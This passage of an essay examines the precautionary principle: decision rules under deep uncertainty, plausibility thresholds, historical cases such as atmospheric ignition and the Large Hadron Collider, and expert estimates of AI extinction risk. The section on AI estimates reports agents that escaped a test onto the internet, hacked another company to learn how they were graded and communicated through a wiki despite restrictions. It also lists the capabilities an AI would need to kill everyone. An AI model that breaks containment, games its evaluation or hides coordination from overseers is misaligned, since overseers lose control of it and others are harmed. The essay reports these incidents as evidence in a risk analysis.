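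| Regret | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Now the officials should treat the lake. The two rules lead to different choices, and their supporters disagree about which choice is the cautious one. Hansson holds that taking precautions means avoiding the worst case, which favours maximin. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke argued in 1993 for minimax regret, because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. They also recommended measures that do some good even if the feared harm never comes, such as climate policies that clean up local pollution.

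The officials could decide using a single probability, the chance that treatment would save the lake. If the lake will die or recover regardless, treating it leaves them 5 worse off. If treatment would save it, they end up 7 better off. Treatment therefore has the higher expected value when the chance that it would save the lake is above 5 in 12, or about 42 per cent. The officials may know whether the chance is above or below 42 per cent even if they cannot give an exact figure.

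Minimax regret has another defect that matters for any government drawing up a list of policies: adding an option that officials will not take can change which of the other options they should choose. Suppose the officials could also buy air pumps, which cost 4 and save the lake only if the pessimists are right that neither nature nor iron acetate will save it. The pumps are worth −16, −4 and −4 in the three columns. Because they do so well in the last column, the largest regret for treatment rises from 5 to 13, while the largest regret for doing nothing rises only from 7 to 8. The pumps themselves have a largest regret of 11. Under this rule, the officials should now do nothing instead of treating the lake.

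*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) describes a standard requirement of consistent choice, which is that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are removed. Minimax regret violates this requirement, but maximin does not. If a government used minimax regret to decide on a ban, a lobbyist could change the decision by proposing a third policy that nobody wanted.

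### Adding one scenario

Both rules depend heavily on which scenarios are listed. Suppose a government must either restrict or allow a technology that might end humanity. In the table, 0 stands for life going on much as it does now, +100 for the benefits of the technology and −1,000 for extinction. The numbers are illustrative.

| Scenario | Restrict | Allow |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is safe and useful | 0 | +100 |
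| The technology kills everyone | 0 | −1,000 |
| A pandemic arrives that only the technology could stop | −1,000 | +100 |

If the list includes only the top two scenarios, the government should restrict under either rule. Its worst outcome is 0 if it restricts and −1,000 if it allows, and its largest regret is 100 if it restricts and 1,000 if it allows. These two scenarios roughly match the treaty example, in which only carrying on leads to extinction.

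Adding the pandemic reverses the result. Both policies can now end in extinction, so they tie under maximin. The usual tie-breaker compares the next-worst outcomes, which are 0 for restricting and +100 for allowing, so it favours allowing. Minimax regret also favours allowing, because the largest regret for restricting rises to 1,100, compared with 1,000 for allowing. If someone then added a scenario in which the technology keeps people alive in permanent misery, valued at −1,200, both rules would favour restriction again.

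None of this depends on the added scenario's probability, so a one-in-a-million pandemic changes the answer as much as one that is already spreading. Hansson concluded that far-fetched scenarios have to be left out, and that a principled cutoff is hard to find. He also concluded that precaution must be symmetrical, so people must look equally hard for disasters on both sides of a decision. In the table, for example, supporters of restriction win if they stop the search after two scenarios.

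Hansson's last warning was that decisions that are cautious on their own may be incautious when combined. For example, a health ministry might close a vaccine laboratory to avoid its own worst case, while a trade ministry bans vaccine imports to avoid its own. Together, the two decisions would leave the country defenceless against an epidemic.

### Two reasons to dwell on the worst case

Someone can care a great deal about the worst case and still care about other outcomes. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak separates two attitudes that could lead a person to do this. One is ambiguity-aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. An ambiguity-averse person who can't give sharp probabilities decides as if the unfavourable ones were true. The other is risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when she knows exactly how likely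 they are.

The difference is clear in the restrict-or-allow table if we leave out the pandemic. If p is the probability that the technology kills everyone, the expected value of allowing it is 100 − 1,100p, and the expected value of restricting it is 0. Allowing it is better if p is below about 9.1 per cent.

Suppose the experts agree only that p lies between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The expected value of allowing the technology then lies between 98.9 and −10. A person who is as averse to ambiguity as possible considers only the −10, so she restricts it. For milder aversion, Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, describes a formula that takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. If the chooser puts three-quarters of the weight on the lowest value, allowing the technology is worth about 17, so she allows it.

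Now suppose that the experts settle on exactly 5 per cent. The expected value of allowing is 45, and the ambiguity-averse person has no more reason to restrict. A risk-avoidant person may still have one. In Buchak's theory, she values an option that has a worse outcome w, and a better outcome b with probability q, as

w + r(q) × (b − w)

where r is her risk function, which turns the probability of doing better into the weight she gives it. If r(q) is simply q, this is ordinary expected value. One of Buchak's examples of a risk-avoidant function is q to the power of 2.5. With a 95 per cent chance of survival, r(q) is about 0.88, and allowing the technology is worth −1,000 + 0.88 × 1,100, or about −32. She restricts it, though she trusts the 5 per cent completely.

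A defender of precaution therefore has to decide whether she objects to the danger or to not knowing how big it is. If she objects to the uncertainty, better measurement could remove her objection without making anyone safer, and a ban with uncertain effects would trouble her for the same reason the technology does. Buchak thinks risk-avoidance is the better foundation, because it picks out the ethical facts that should matter to people who favour precaution. Buchak seems to be right about extinction, since most people who fear it would not be reassured to hear that the chance was precisely 5 per cent.

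Risk-avoidance also avoids the problem with added scenarios. If the government adds the pandemic to its list at a probability of one in a million, the value of restricting drops from 0 to about −0.0025, too little to change the decision. But the government again needs at least rough probabilities.

Buchak argues that people choosing for others whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. On this view, a government should be risk-avoidant on behalf of its people, even though many of them happily take risks. For example, a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to set off without mending them, but she doesn't need their permission to mend them and arrive late, even if they would all rather have taken the chance.

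Buchak applies this to climate policy with invented numbers. An industrious policy carries a 5 per cent chance of severe warming, which is worth −10,000 to future people, and gives them 500 otherwise. A precautionary policy cuts the chance to 1 per cent but gives them 0 otherwise. The expected values are −25 and −100, so someone who maximises expected value chooses the industrious policy. With the risk function above, the values are about −764 and −248, so the precautionary policy is much better. Nobody knows how future people feel about risk, so Buchak thinks present people should choose the precautionary policy for them.

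She does set a limit on risk aversion, speculating that a reasonable person might care about the worse half of the outcomes about five times as much as the better half, but not much more. Maximin exceeds this limit because it puts all the weight on the worst outcome and leaves no room for being venturesome. In her theory, a large enough benefit can therefore outweigh a risk of disaster, though it has to be a good deal larger than expected value would require.

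Buchak's argument fits extinction less well than it fits climate change. Buchak asks what future people could complain about, but if humanity dies out, most of those people will never exist. Present people would have a complaint, but many of them might want the technology. Buchak also leaves open what a group should do when a policy could turn out either wonderful or terrible and the benefits would go to present people who like risk. A technology that could cure many diseases or kill everyone is close to this case.

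### Is the principle incoherent?

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle cannot be a rule for choosing actions at all, because it contradicts other rules that a sensible chooser should accept. He calls an outcome fatal if it is bad enough to trigger precaution, and he leaves the exact cut-off open. The stronger of his two proofs starts from four premises:

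- **Precaution:** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, one should prefer the other act. This applies only when the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- **Trade-offs:** If a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of an even better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
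- **Dominance:** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, one should not prefer the other.
- **Total order:** One can rank any two acts, and the rankings are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The proof shows that nobody can consistently hold all four together. The main conflict is between precaution and trade-offs. A bold policy might carry a 6 per cent chance of extinction and a good chance of abolishing most disease, while a careful policy carries a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a smaller chance of abolishing disease. If trade-offs are allowed, some medical benefit is large enough to make the two policies equally good. But if 6 per cent is sufficiently more than 2 per cent, precaution requires the chooser to prefer the careful policy however large the benefit is. Peterson concluded that the principle must be abandoned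 as a guide to action, though it might still guide beliefs.

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepts the logic of the proof that the principle is incoherent but rejects its premises. He first objects that the premises require a complete list of possible outcomes, while many writers think precaution matters most when some outcomes are unknown, as chlorofluorocarbons' damage to the ozone layer once was. This objection would limit where the proof applies but not refute it.

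His next objection is to the trade-off condition, which says that a better chance of a benefit can make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. Supporters of precaution already reject this. As Peterson himself describes their view, some outcomes are so bad that one should avoid them even if that means giving up enormous benefits. Combining precaution with the condition therefore produces a contradiction, but the fault need not lie with precaution.

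Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's version of precaution gets some cases wrong. In his example, a team repairing a leaking nuclear plant can use method X or method Y. To put rough numbers on it, suppose Y kills the team in one situation, which has a 20 per cent chance, while X kills them in any of five other situations, each with a chance of about 10 per cent. Any cautious person would choose Y, since its total risk is 20 per cent and X's is about 50. But under Peterson's version, the team would compare only the most likely fatal situation for each method, 20 per cent for Y and about 10 for X, and so choose X.

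Stewart has since rebuilt the proof to meet most of these objections. He drops dominance and total order, so some options may be impossible to compare. He also replaces the trade-off condition with a much weaker one, which requires only that there be one pair of options with the same possible outcomes where the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. Under his version of precaution, that option is never acceptable, so the contradiction returns. His version also adds up all the situations that lead to the same catastrophe, so the leaking reactor is no longer a counterexample.

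Precaution can still be consistent. A person who would never accept a sufficiently higher chance of extinction for any benefit can reject Stewart's trade-off condition without contradicting herself, but she cannot make a single exception. Most people would probably accept a slightly higher risk to end all disease, so they need a more flexible principle. Buchak's theory is one, and she shows that it is compatible with the requirements of rational choice in Peterson's proof.

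Stewart offers another rule. The chooser first keeps only the options that are best on at least one credible estimate of the probabilities. She then picks the one whose lowest expected value across those estimates is highest. If the credible estimates of p in the restrict-or-allow case run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, each policy is best on some estimate, so she keeps both. The lowest expected value is −10 for allowing and 0 for restricting, so she restricts. If the estimates stop at 5 per cent, restricting is never best, so she allows.

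The choice then depends on the highest estimate that counts as credible and on how bad extinction is. If extinction is valued at −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, the threshold falls from about 9 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the steps, so that the chooser avoids catastrophe first and only then maximises expected value. People who think no benefit can make up for extinction will prefer this order, but it again commits them to a principle that allows no exceptions.

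### Robust decision making

All these rules are ways to choose the best option from a fixed list. In *There is no core to precaution*, Thalos (2009) objected to Gardiner that no single formula can capture precaution. She took her examples from navigation, where precaution consists of different practices at different stages, from facing a problem to resolving it. A captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and changes course when the lookout sees something. This is closer to how engineers and planners handle deep uncertainty.

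One of their methods is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation, around 2000. Its aim, as Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explains, is to make better decisions without better predictions. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, go through an early study by David Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether a government cutting carbon emissions should tax carbon, subsidise energy-saving technology or do both. The method goes roughly like this:

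1. **Build a model.** Robalino and Lempert simulated a varied population of energy users, whose choices affected the economy and the climate, and so affected later choices.
2. **List the policies.** They compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination.
3. **Set a range for whatever is uncertain.** They could fix the carbon dioxide level before industrialisation at 280 parts per million. For other quantities, such as how strongly energy costs affect growth, they had only a range.
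4. **Simulate many futures.** They used a search program to pick 1,611 combinations of values that stood in for all the possible ones.
5. **Find where each policy fails.** They identified the five quantities that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and worked out each policy's regret in every future.
6. **Look for exceptions and revise.** Analysts search the remaining possibilities for futures in which the favoured policy does badly, improve the policy or add a new one, and run the model again.
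7. **Set triggers.** The government decides in advance what it will watch for and what it will change if it sees it.

The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and if the new technologies either became much cheaper with scale or users learned from using them. The researchers could also show which probabilities would favour each policy. The combination was preferable as long as severe climate damage and an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale were both at least moderately likely. Ministers who could never have agreed on exact probabilities might still agree that both were at least that likely.

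Planners then choose a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if another would do better in the future they think most likely. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this method brings probabilities back in unnoticed, since counting the futures in which a policy succeeds looks very much like treating those futures as equally likely. They suggest the worry may have an answer, and compare the method to approval voting, in which each voter approves every candidate who is good enough and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Here the voters are different possible views of the future.

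The voting comparison also shows what goes wrong when one of the failures is extinction. A future in which a policy kills everyone casts one vote against it, and so does a future in which the policy is mildly disappointing. Suppose analysts run 1,000 futures for a new technology, with these invented results:

| Policy | Survival with large benefits | Survival with few benefits | Extinction caused by the technology | Extinction from other causes |
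|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 905 | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Restrict | 0 | 965 | 5 | 30 |
| Approve in stages | 700 | 276 | 12 | 12 |

If a tolerable result means survival with large benefits, allowing the technology is the most robust policy, with 905 successes in 1,000 runs, although it also leads to the most extinctions. If it means survival alone, approval in stages is the most robust, with 976 successes, compared with 965 for restriction and 955 for allowing the technology. The planners therefore need to say at the start that extinction is a different kind of failure. The method cannot determine how many disappointing futures are worth accepting to avoid one extinction. The 24 extinctions under approval in stages also do not amount to a 2.4 per cent risk, because adding 200 more versions of the same laboratory accident would raise the count without any new evidence.

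Robust decision making is more useful for improving the options. In the table, restricting and allowing both have serious weaknesses, and a government that compared only those two would never have found the third policy, staged approval. Analysts can look for what is common to the 12 futures in which the technology still causes extinction under staged approval. If the technology is a virus engineered to control pests, for example, they might find that in all 12 it spreads to a second species before it reaches people. Regulators could then require developers to test the virus on that species before approval and to design it to die out after a few generations.

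They could also use the same discovery as a trigger for stopping, by monitoring the second species and halting all releases at the first infection. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that AI regulators, who also face deep uncertainty, be able to act early, scale up their response and change it quickly as conditions change, with risk thresholds suited to complex systems.

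A warning of extinction is useful only if it comes early enough to act on, and the model can help only with dangers its builders thought of. If the path to extinction would begin with a visible accident, a government can reasonably start with a permissive policy and tighten it later. But if the dangerous futures look the same as the safe ones until it is too late, any restriction has to be in place from the beginning.

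## How plausible must a threat be before it justifies action?

All the decision rules so far require someone to decide which dangers are credible. The knowledge condition must demand less than proof, since nobody needs a special principle to justify acting on proven dangers. But it must rule out some imaginable catastrophes, because people can imagine any action leading to one, and the precautionary principle would then forbid everything. Neither the Rio Declaration nor the Wingspread statement gives this lower limit.

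### Where to set the limit

One proposal is to ignore any risk below a minimum probability. Risk specialists call such a risk *de minimis*, after a legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. According to *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* (Carter and Peterson, 2014), the US Food and Drug Administration introduced the idea in the 1980s because many substances can in principle cause cancer but are very unlikely to in the amounts people use. The paper also gives the example of certain food additives with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion, which is so low that such an additive would probably kill nobody even if everyone on Earth ate it.

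A cut-off chosen for food additives may be too high for extinction. If eight billion people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying from an additive, about 8,000 of them will die. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction also means 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, but extinction would prevent every later generation from existing too. The probability may also be hard to estimate. Carter and Peterson point out that experts don't need an exact figure if they can judge that the risk is below the cut-off, but experts who disagree about how a disaster would happen may also disagree about whether the risk is that low.

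In *Is the Precautionary Principle Unscientific?* (2003), the bioethicist David Resnik argued that precaution is compatible with science as long as the threat is plausible, and that a threat can be plausible before anyone can say how probable it is. In practice, this means asking whether the threat could come about through a chain of causes that fits what scientists already know.

Asking for a mechanism is a good way to weed out fantasies, but waiting for a complete explanation can delay action on a real danger. Workers were dying from asbestos before doctors could explain exactly how the fibres cause disease, so requiring that explanation first would have been a mistake. An event with a credible mechanism can also be extremely unlikely. For example, scientists understand fairly well how a giant asteroid would kill people, but one is very unlikely to hit Earth next year.

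In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2021) describes a test in which a regulator first asks whether there are good grounds for treating a harm as a real possibility. The severity of the harm lowers the amount of further evidence needed only if there are such grounds. The fear that 5G phone networks damage people's health fails at the first step because it has no credible scientific basis, however many people the networks would supposedly harm. If scientists did have good grounds to fear a catastrophe from reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, even limited evidence would be enough to hold the technology back.

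A real possibility does not need a precise probability, but Hopster thinks it needs some evidence, which people could express as a rough range. He admits that the boundary is vague. His order of steps is still useful because it stops people from making up for having no evidence by describing a bigger disaster.

### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) proposes that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors already work this way. They admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one person who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts do the reverse and acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones.

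Expected value gives the same result. If a precaution costs C and would completely remove a risk of losing L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C ÷ L. For a precaution that costs £1 million, the bar moves like this:

| Possible loss | Probability above which the precaution is worth taking |
|---|---|
| £10 million | 10% |
| £1 billion | 0.1% |
| £1 trillion | One in a million |

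As the possible loss grows without limit, the plausibility required by Price's rule falls to zero, so a person can justify any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. The rule therefore needs something like Hopster's first step.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too dangerous. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100. The engineers were much closer, since two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster.

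As rules of thumb for new risks, Price suggests that decision makers listen to the experts, expect to dislike what they hear, and ignore attacks on the experts' motives unless those attacks bear on whether the advice is credible. He applies these rules to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He objects that the editors dismissed leading scientists without the expertise or very high certainty needed to do so. He does not claim that the doomsday was likely.

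He suggested commercial aviation as a very crude guide to what would be safe enough. About 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year work out to roughly one accident per ten million flights, which he treated as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The figure is hard to use because AI has no natural unit comparable to a flight. The limit could apply to each new system, each year or the technology as a whole.

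A low bar for investigating a threat is also much easier to defend than a low bar for banning something. An investigation that finds nothing costs a few salaries, whereas an unnecessary ban may leave people without medicines, and some restrictions could themselves be dangerous. Price's argument works for deciding whom to listen to, but it doesn't justify any particular remedy on its own.

Carter and Peterson point out that people disagree about how bad a harm is, which raises a different problem for requiring less evidence when the harm is worse. An environmental agency may think the loss of an Alaskan salmon species is severe, while a construction company that wants to build there does not. The agency's view would justify action on weaker evidence than the company's would. Counting a harm as severe whenever anyone thinks it is would set a low standard of evidence in almost every case. This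 disagreement matters much less for extinction, which would also kill the people who stand to gain from taking the risk. People still disagree about how much weight to give future generations, but nearly everyone can agree that the standard of evidence should be low.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Edward Teller, who was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released by this fusion might heat the neighbouring air until it fused as well, spreading the reaction around the world. Hydrogen in the oceans might also fuse.

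Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who led the research. Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures.

Fusion could spread through the atmosphere only if it produced energy faster than the hot gas lost it. Each nitrogen nucleus has seven positive charges, so the nuclei repel each other strongly and rarely fuse, even at enormous temperatures. These charges also sharply deflect passing electrons, which then give off radiation and cool the gas. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy gains and losses in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They deliberately made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the losses would be larger. But they recommended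 more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They dated the report August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear test, although physicists had worked through the main argument before the test.

People still disagree about whether anyone set a maximum acceptable risk. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe denied that any such probability existed and said ignition was impossible. If Buck's account is right, Compton accepted a risk equal to about 7,000 expected deaths among the people then alive, without asking them.

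Teller's mechanism was credible enough to justify a few weeks of calculation, which removed most of the reason for worry. A low threshold for plausibility should work this way when the action it triggers is an inquiry. The physicists' confidence was justified, but some of their successors were wrong about a related question. In March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to release about as much energy as six million tons of TNT. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. It reacted, making the explosion about two and a half times as large as predicted, and fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists had left out a reaction, the same kind of mistake that would have mattered in 1945.

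### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash protons together. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets, or a collapse of empty space into a more stable state. Two critics, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the machine, but the judge dismissed the case.

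CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, had published a safety study in 2003 and asked five physicists for another. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), John Ellis and his co-authors relied mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the Earth with energies at least as high as the collider's. They calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of at least a hundred thousand complete collider programmes on the Earth without destroying it. This argument does not depend on knowing what the collisions produce.

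However, the cosmic-ray argument has a gap. A cosmic ray strikes a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates moves at nearly the speed of light and might pass through the planet. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. Most physicists expected any tiny black hole to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed this.

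Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano assumed, for the sake of argument, that black holes do not evaporate. They found that on some theories a black hole trapped inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the black hole did any damage. On theories where it would grow faster, cosmic rays should also have produced black holes inside white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars. The white dwarfs would have trapped these black holes and been consumed from within, yet astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old. The Earth's own survival is weaker evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice.

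Most of the people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, which wanted to switch the machine on. This does not make their argument wrong, and outsiders could check it. But the review would have been more reassuring if CERN had also paid a separate group to look for mistakes.

### A calculation is only as good as the argument behind it

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used the collider as their test case in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They pointed out that a calculated probability is really the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. An argument can fail because the theory is wrong, because the model leaves something out, or because somebody made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full risk is therefore a sum:

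P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

The earlier example had a calculated risk of one in a billion, a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and a one in 1,000 risk of disaster if there is one:

P(disaster) = 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so even if the physicists refine the calculation until it gives one in a trillion, the total is still about one in a million. A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by a different route helps much more. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. The white dwarfs provide such a second argument, because they support the collider's safety even if Hawking was wrong.

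The weak point is the estimate of the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed, which in the example is only a guess. A flaw in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If somebody found a mistake in an engineer's proof that a new bridge cannot destroy the planet, the chance of the bridge doing so would still be practically zero. The correction therefore matters most where there is already an independent reason to worry, as with a new virus.

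The same sum helps with a puzzle that Carter and Peterson raise about minimum probabilities. Suppose a scientist puts the risk that a substance will cause cancer at one in a billion, but her assessment has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. Multiplying the two gives one in 100 billion, so the substance appears safer the less anyone trusts the assessment. Carter and Peterson rightly reject this conclusion. They also reject setting separate limits for the risk and for confidence in the assessment, because a tiny drop in confidence could then outweigh a huge drop in the risk.

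The multiplication leaves out the 99 per cent chance that the assessment is wrong. The substance still carries some risk in that case, and the scientist has to add it. If that risk is one in 1,000, the total is also about one in 1,000, which is far too high to ignore. The puzzle then becomes the practical problem of estimating how dangerous the substance is if she is mistaken.

Hopster answers the puzzle differently, by defending multiplying provided that the outcome is fixed and is already the worst that could realistically happen. Weaker evidence for that outcome then gives less reason for precaution. This seems right for extinction, since no outcome could be deadlier, but it applies only to evidence of danger, and weaker evidence that something is safe gives more reason for precaution. People who say only that "the science is uncertain" often don't specify whether they mean the evidence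 of danger or the evidence of safety.

Possible errors also affect small estimates much more than large ones. A one in 1,000 chance of a mistake raised the physicists' figure a thousandfold. Suppose instead that an argument puts the risk of extinction at 50 per cent, but has a one in three chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is still about 34 per cent. Dismissing a large estimate therefore requires being nearly certain that the argument for it fails.

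### Estimates of extinction from AI

Katja Grace and her co-authors surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome that bad.

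The survey is now mainly of historical interest because AI has advanced so much since, but it shows how unreliable the estimates were. When a different group was asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10 per cent. That was higher than the median for AI causing such a disaster in any way, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one.

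The estimates became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also quoted two of his former colleagues. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

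Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave no figure but saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

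Critics have accused AI companies of using such warnings to advertise how powerful their products are. That does not explain Coxon's behaviour well, because he told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left before any of his shares vested. But his sincerity is not evidence that he is right. People who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so safety researchers' views are not a random sample of expert opinion, but these researchers do see systems before the public does. VandeHei and Allen called the warnings impossible to validate but thought it reckless not to take them seriously.

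In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, the data scientist Sebastian Benthall (2026) objects that the warnings about AI don't name a definite hazard. Benthall breaks a risk down into a hazard, the people or things exposed to it, and their vulnerability. If the fear is that AI will help somebody design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, and virologists know more than AI researchers about whether such a virus is possible. Benthall concludes that people who take the danger seriously should also worry about public health. This is good advice about remedies, but a less convincing reason to disregard AI. If AI greatly increases the number of people who can design a dangerous virus, it increases the risk even though the virus is the direct hazard.

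Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate. In an October magazine essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent, though he did not claim precision. He expected several fundamental debates about AI safety to stay unresolved until it was too late to change course, and he wanted developers to pause now.

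Irving also described the skills an AI system would need to kill everyone, which *Media Monitor* (2026) lists as hacking, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. Some of this has already happened on a small scale. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of agents from the AI company OpenAI got onto the internet during a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find out how they were being graded. Other agents communicated through an old wiki site despite restrictions. The early steps of the mechanism are therefore more than credible, but how an AI system would get from breaking into computers to killing every human remains a matter of argument.

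These estimates are enough to justify investigating the danger under any of the tests above. They are far above any proposed minimum probability, and Hubinger's is about a million times Price's aviation figure. Whether they justify a pause depends much more on how reliable they are.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan regard AI as a "normal" technology rather than a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They explain that normal technologies can still transform society, as electricity did. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), their reply to the September warnings did not directly address Hubinger's 10 per cent. They argued that safety cannot depend on alignment alone. In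 their view, companies should also restrict and monitor AI systems, organisations should use AI to defend against AI attacks, and governments should prepare vital services to recover from attacks that succeed.

They had argued against relying on probability estimates two years earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). There are no similar past cases to count, and AI has no well-tested theory like the one astronomers use to calculate the risk from asteroids. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and they argued that the resulting figures are feelings dressed up as numbers.

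Some forecasters have good records on elections and wars, but those records do not show whether they can estimate very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. Even if she was right, there was a 37 per cent chance of that result, so it hardly distinguishes her from someone who said 0.01 per cent. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction afterwards.

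Experts do not necessarily converge when they argue with each other. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion and rewards for persuasive arguments did little to narrow the gap.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
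|---|---|---|
| Top forecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |

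The rows cover different events and periods, so they don't show a trend. Narayanan and Kapoor also raised the political objection that a democratic government has to justify restrictions to people who disagree with it, and that a private hunch, even an expert's, is not a justification.

One answer is that governments always act on some view of the risk. A government that lets a company release a new system is treating the danger as small enough to accept, even if no official has estimated it. The philosopher John Broome, whom Hopster quotes, argues that people should assign probabilities as well as they can on the available evidence, because a lack of firm figures is no reason to stop weighing outcomes. Hopster replies that assigning probabilities can produce false precision. But an official can avoid false precision by writing down a range, such as "between 0.4 and 50 per cent", and others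 can then see what she assumed and argue with it.

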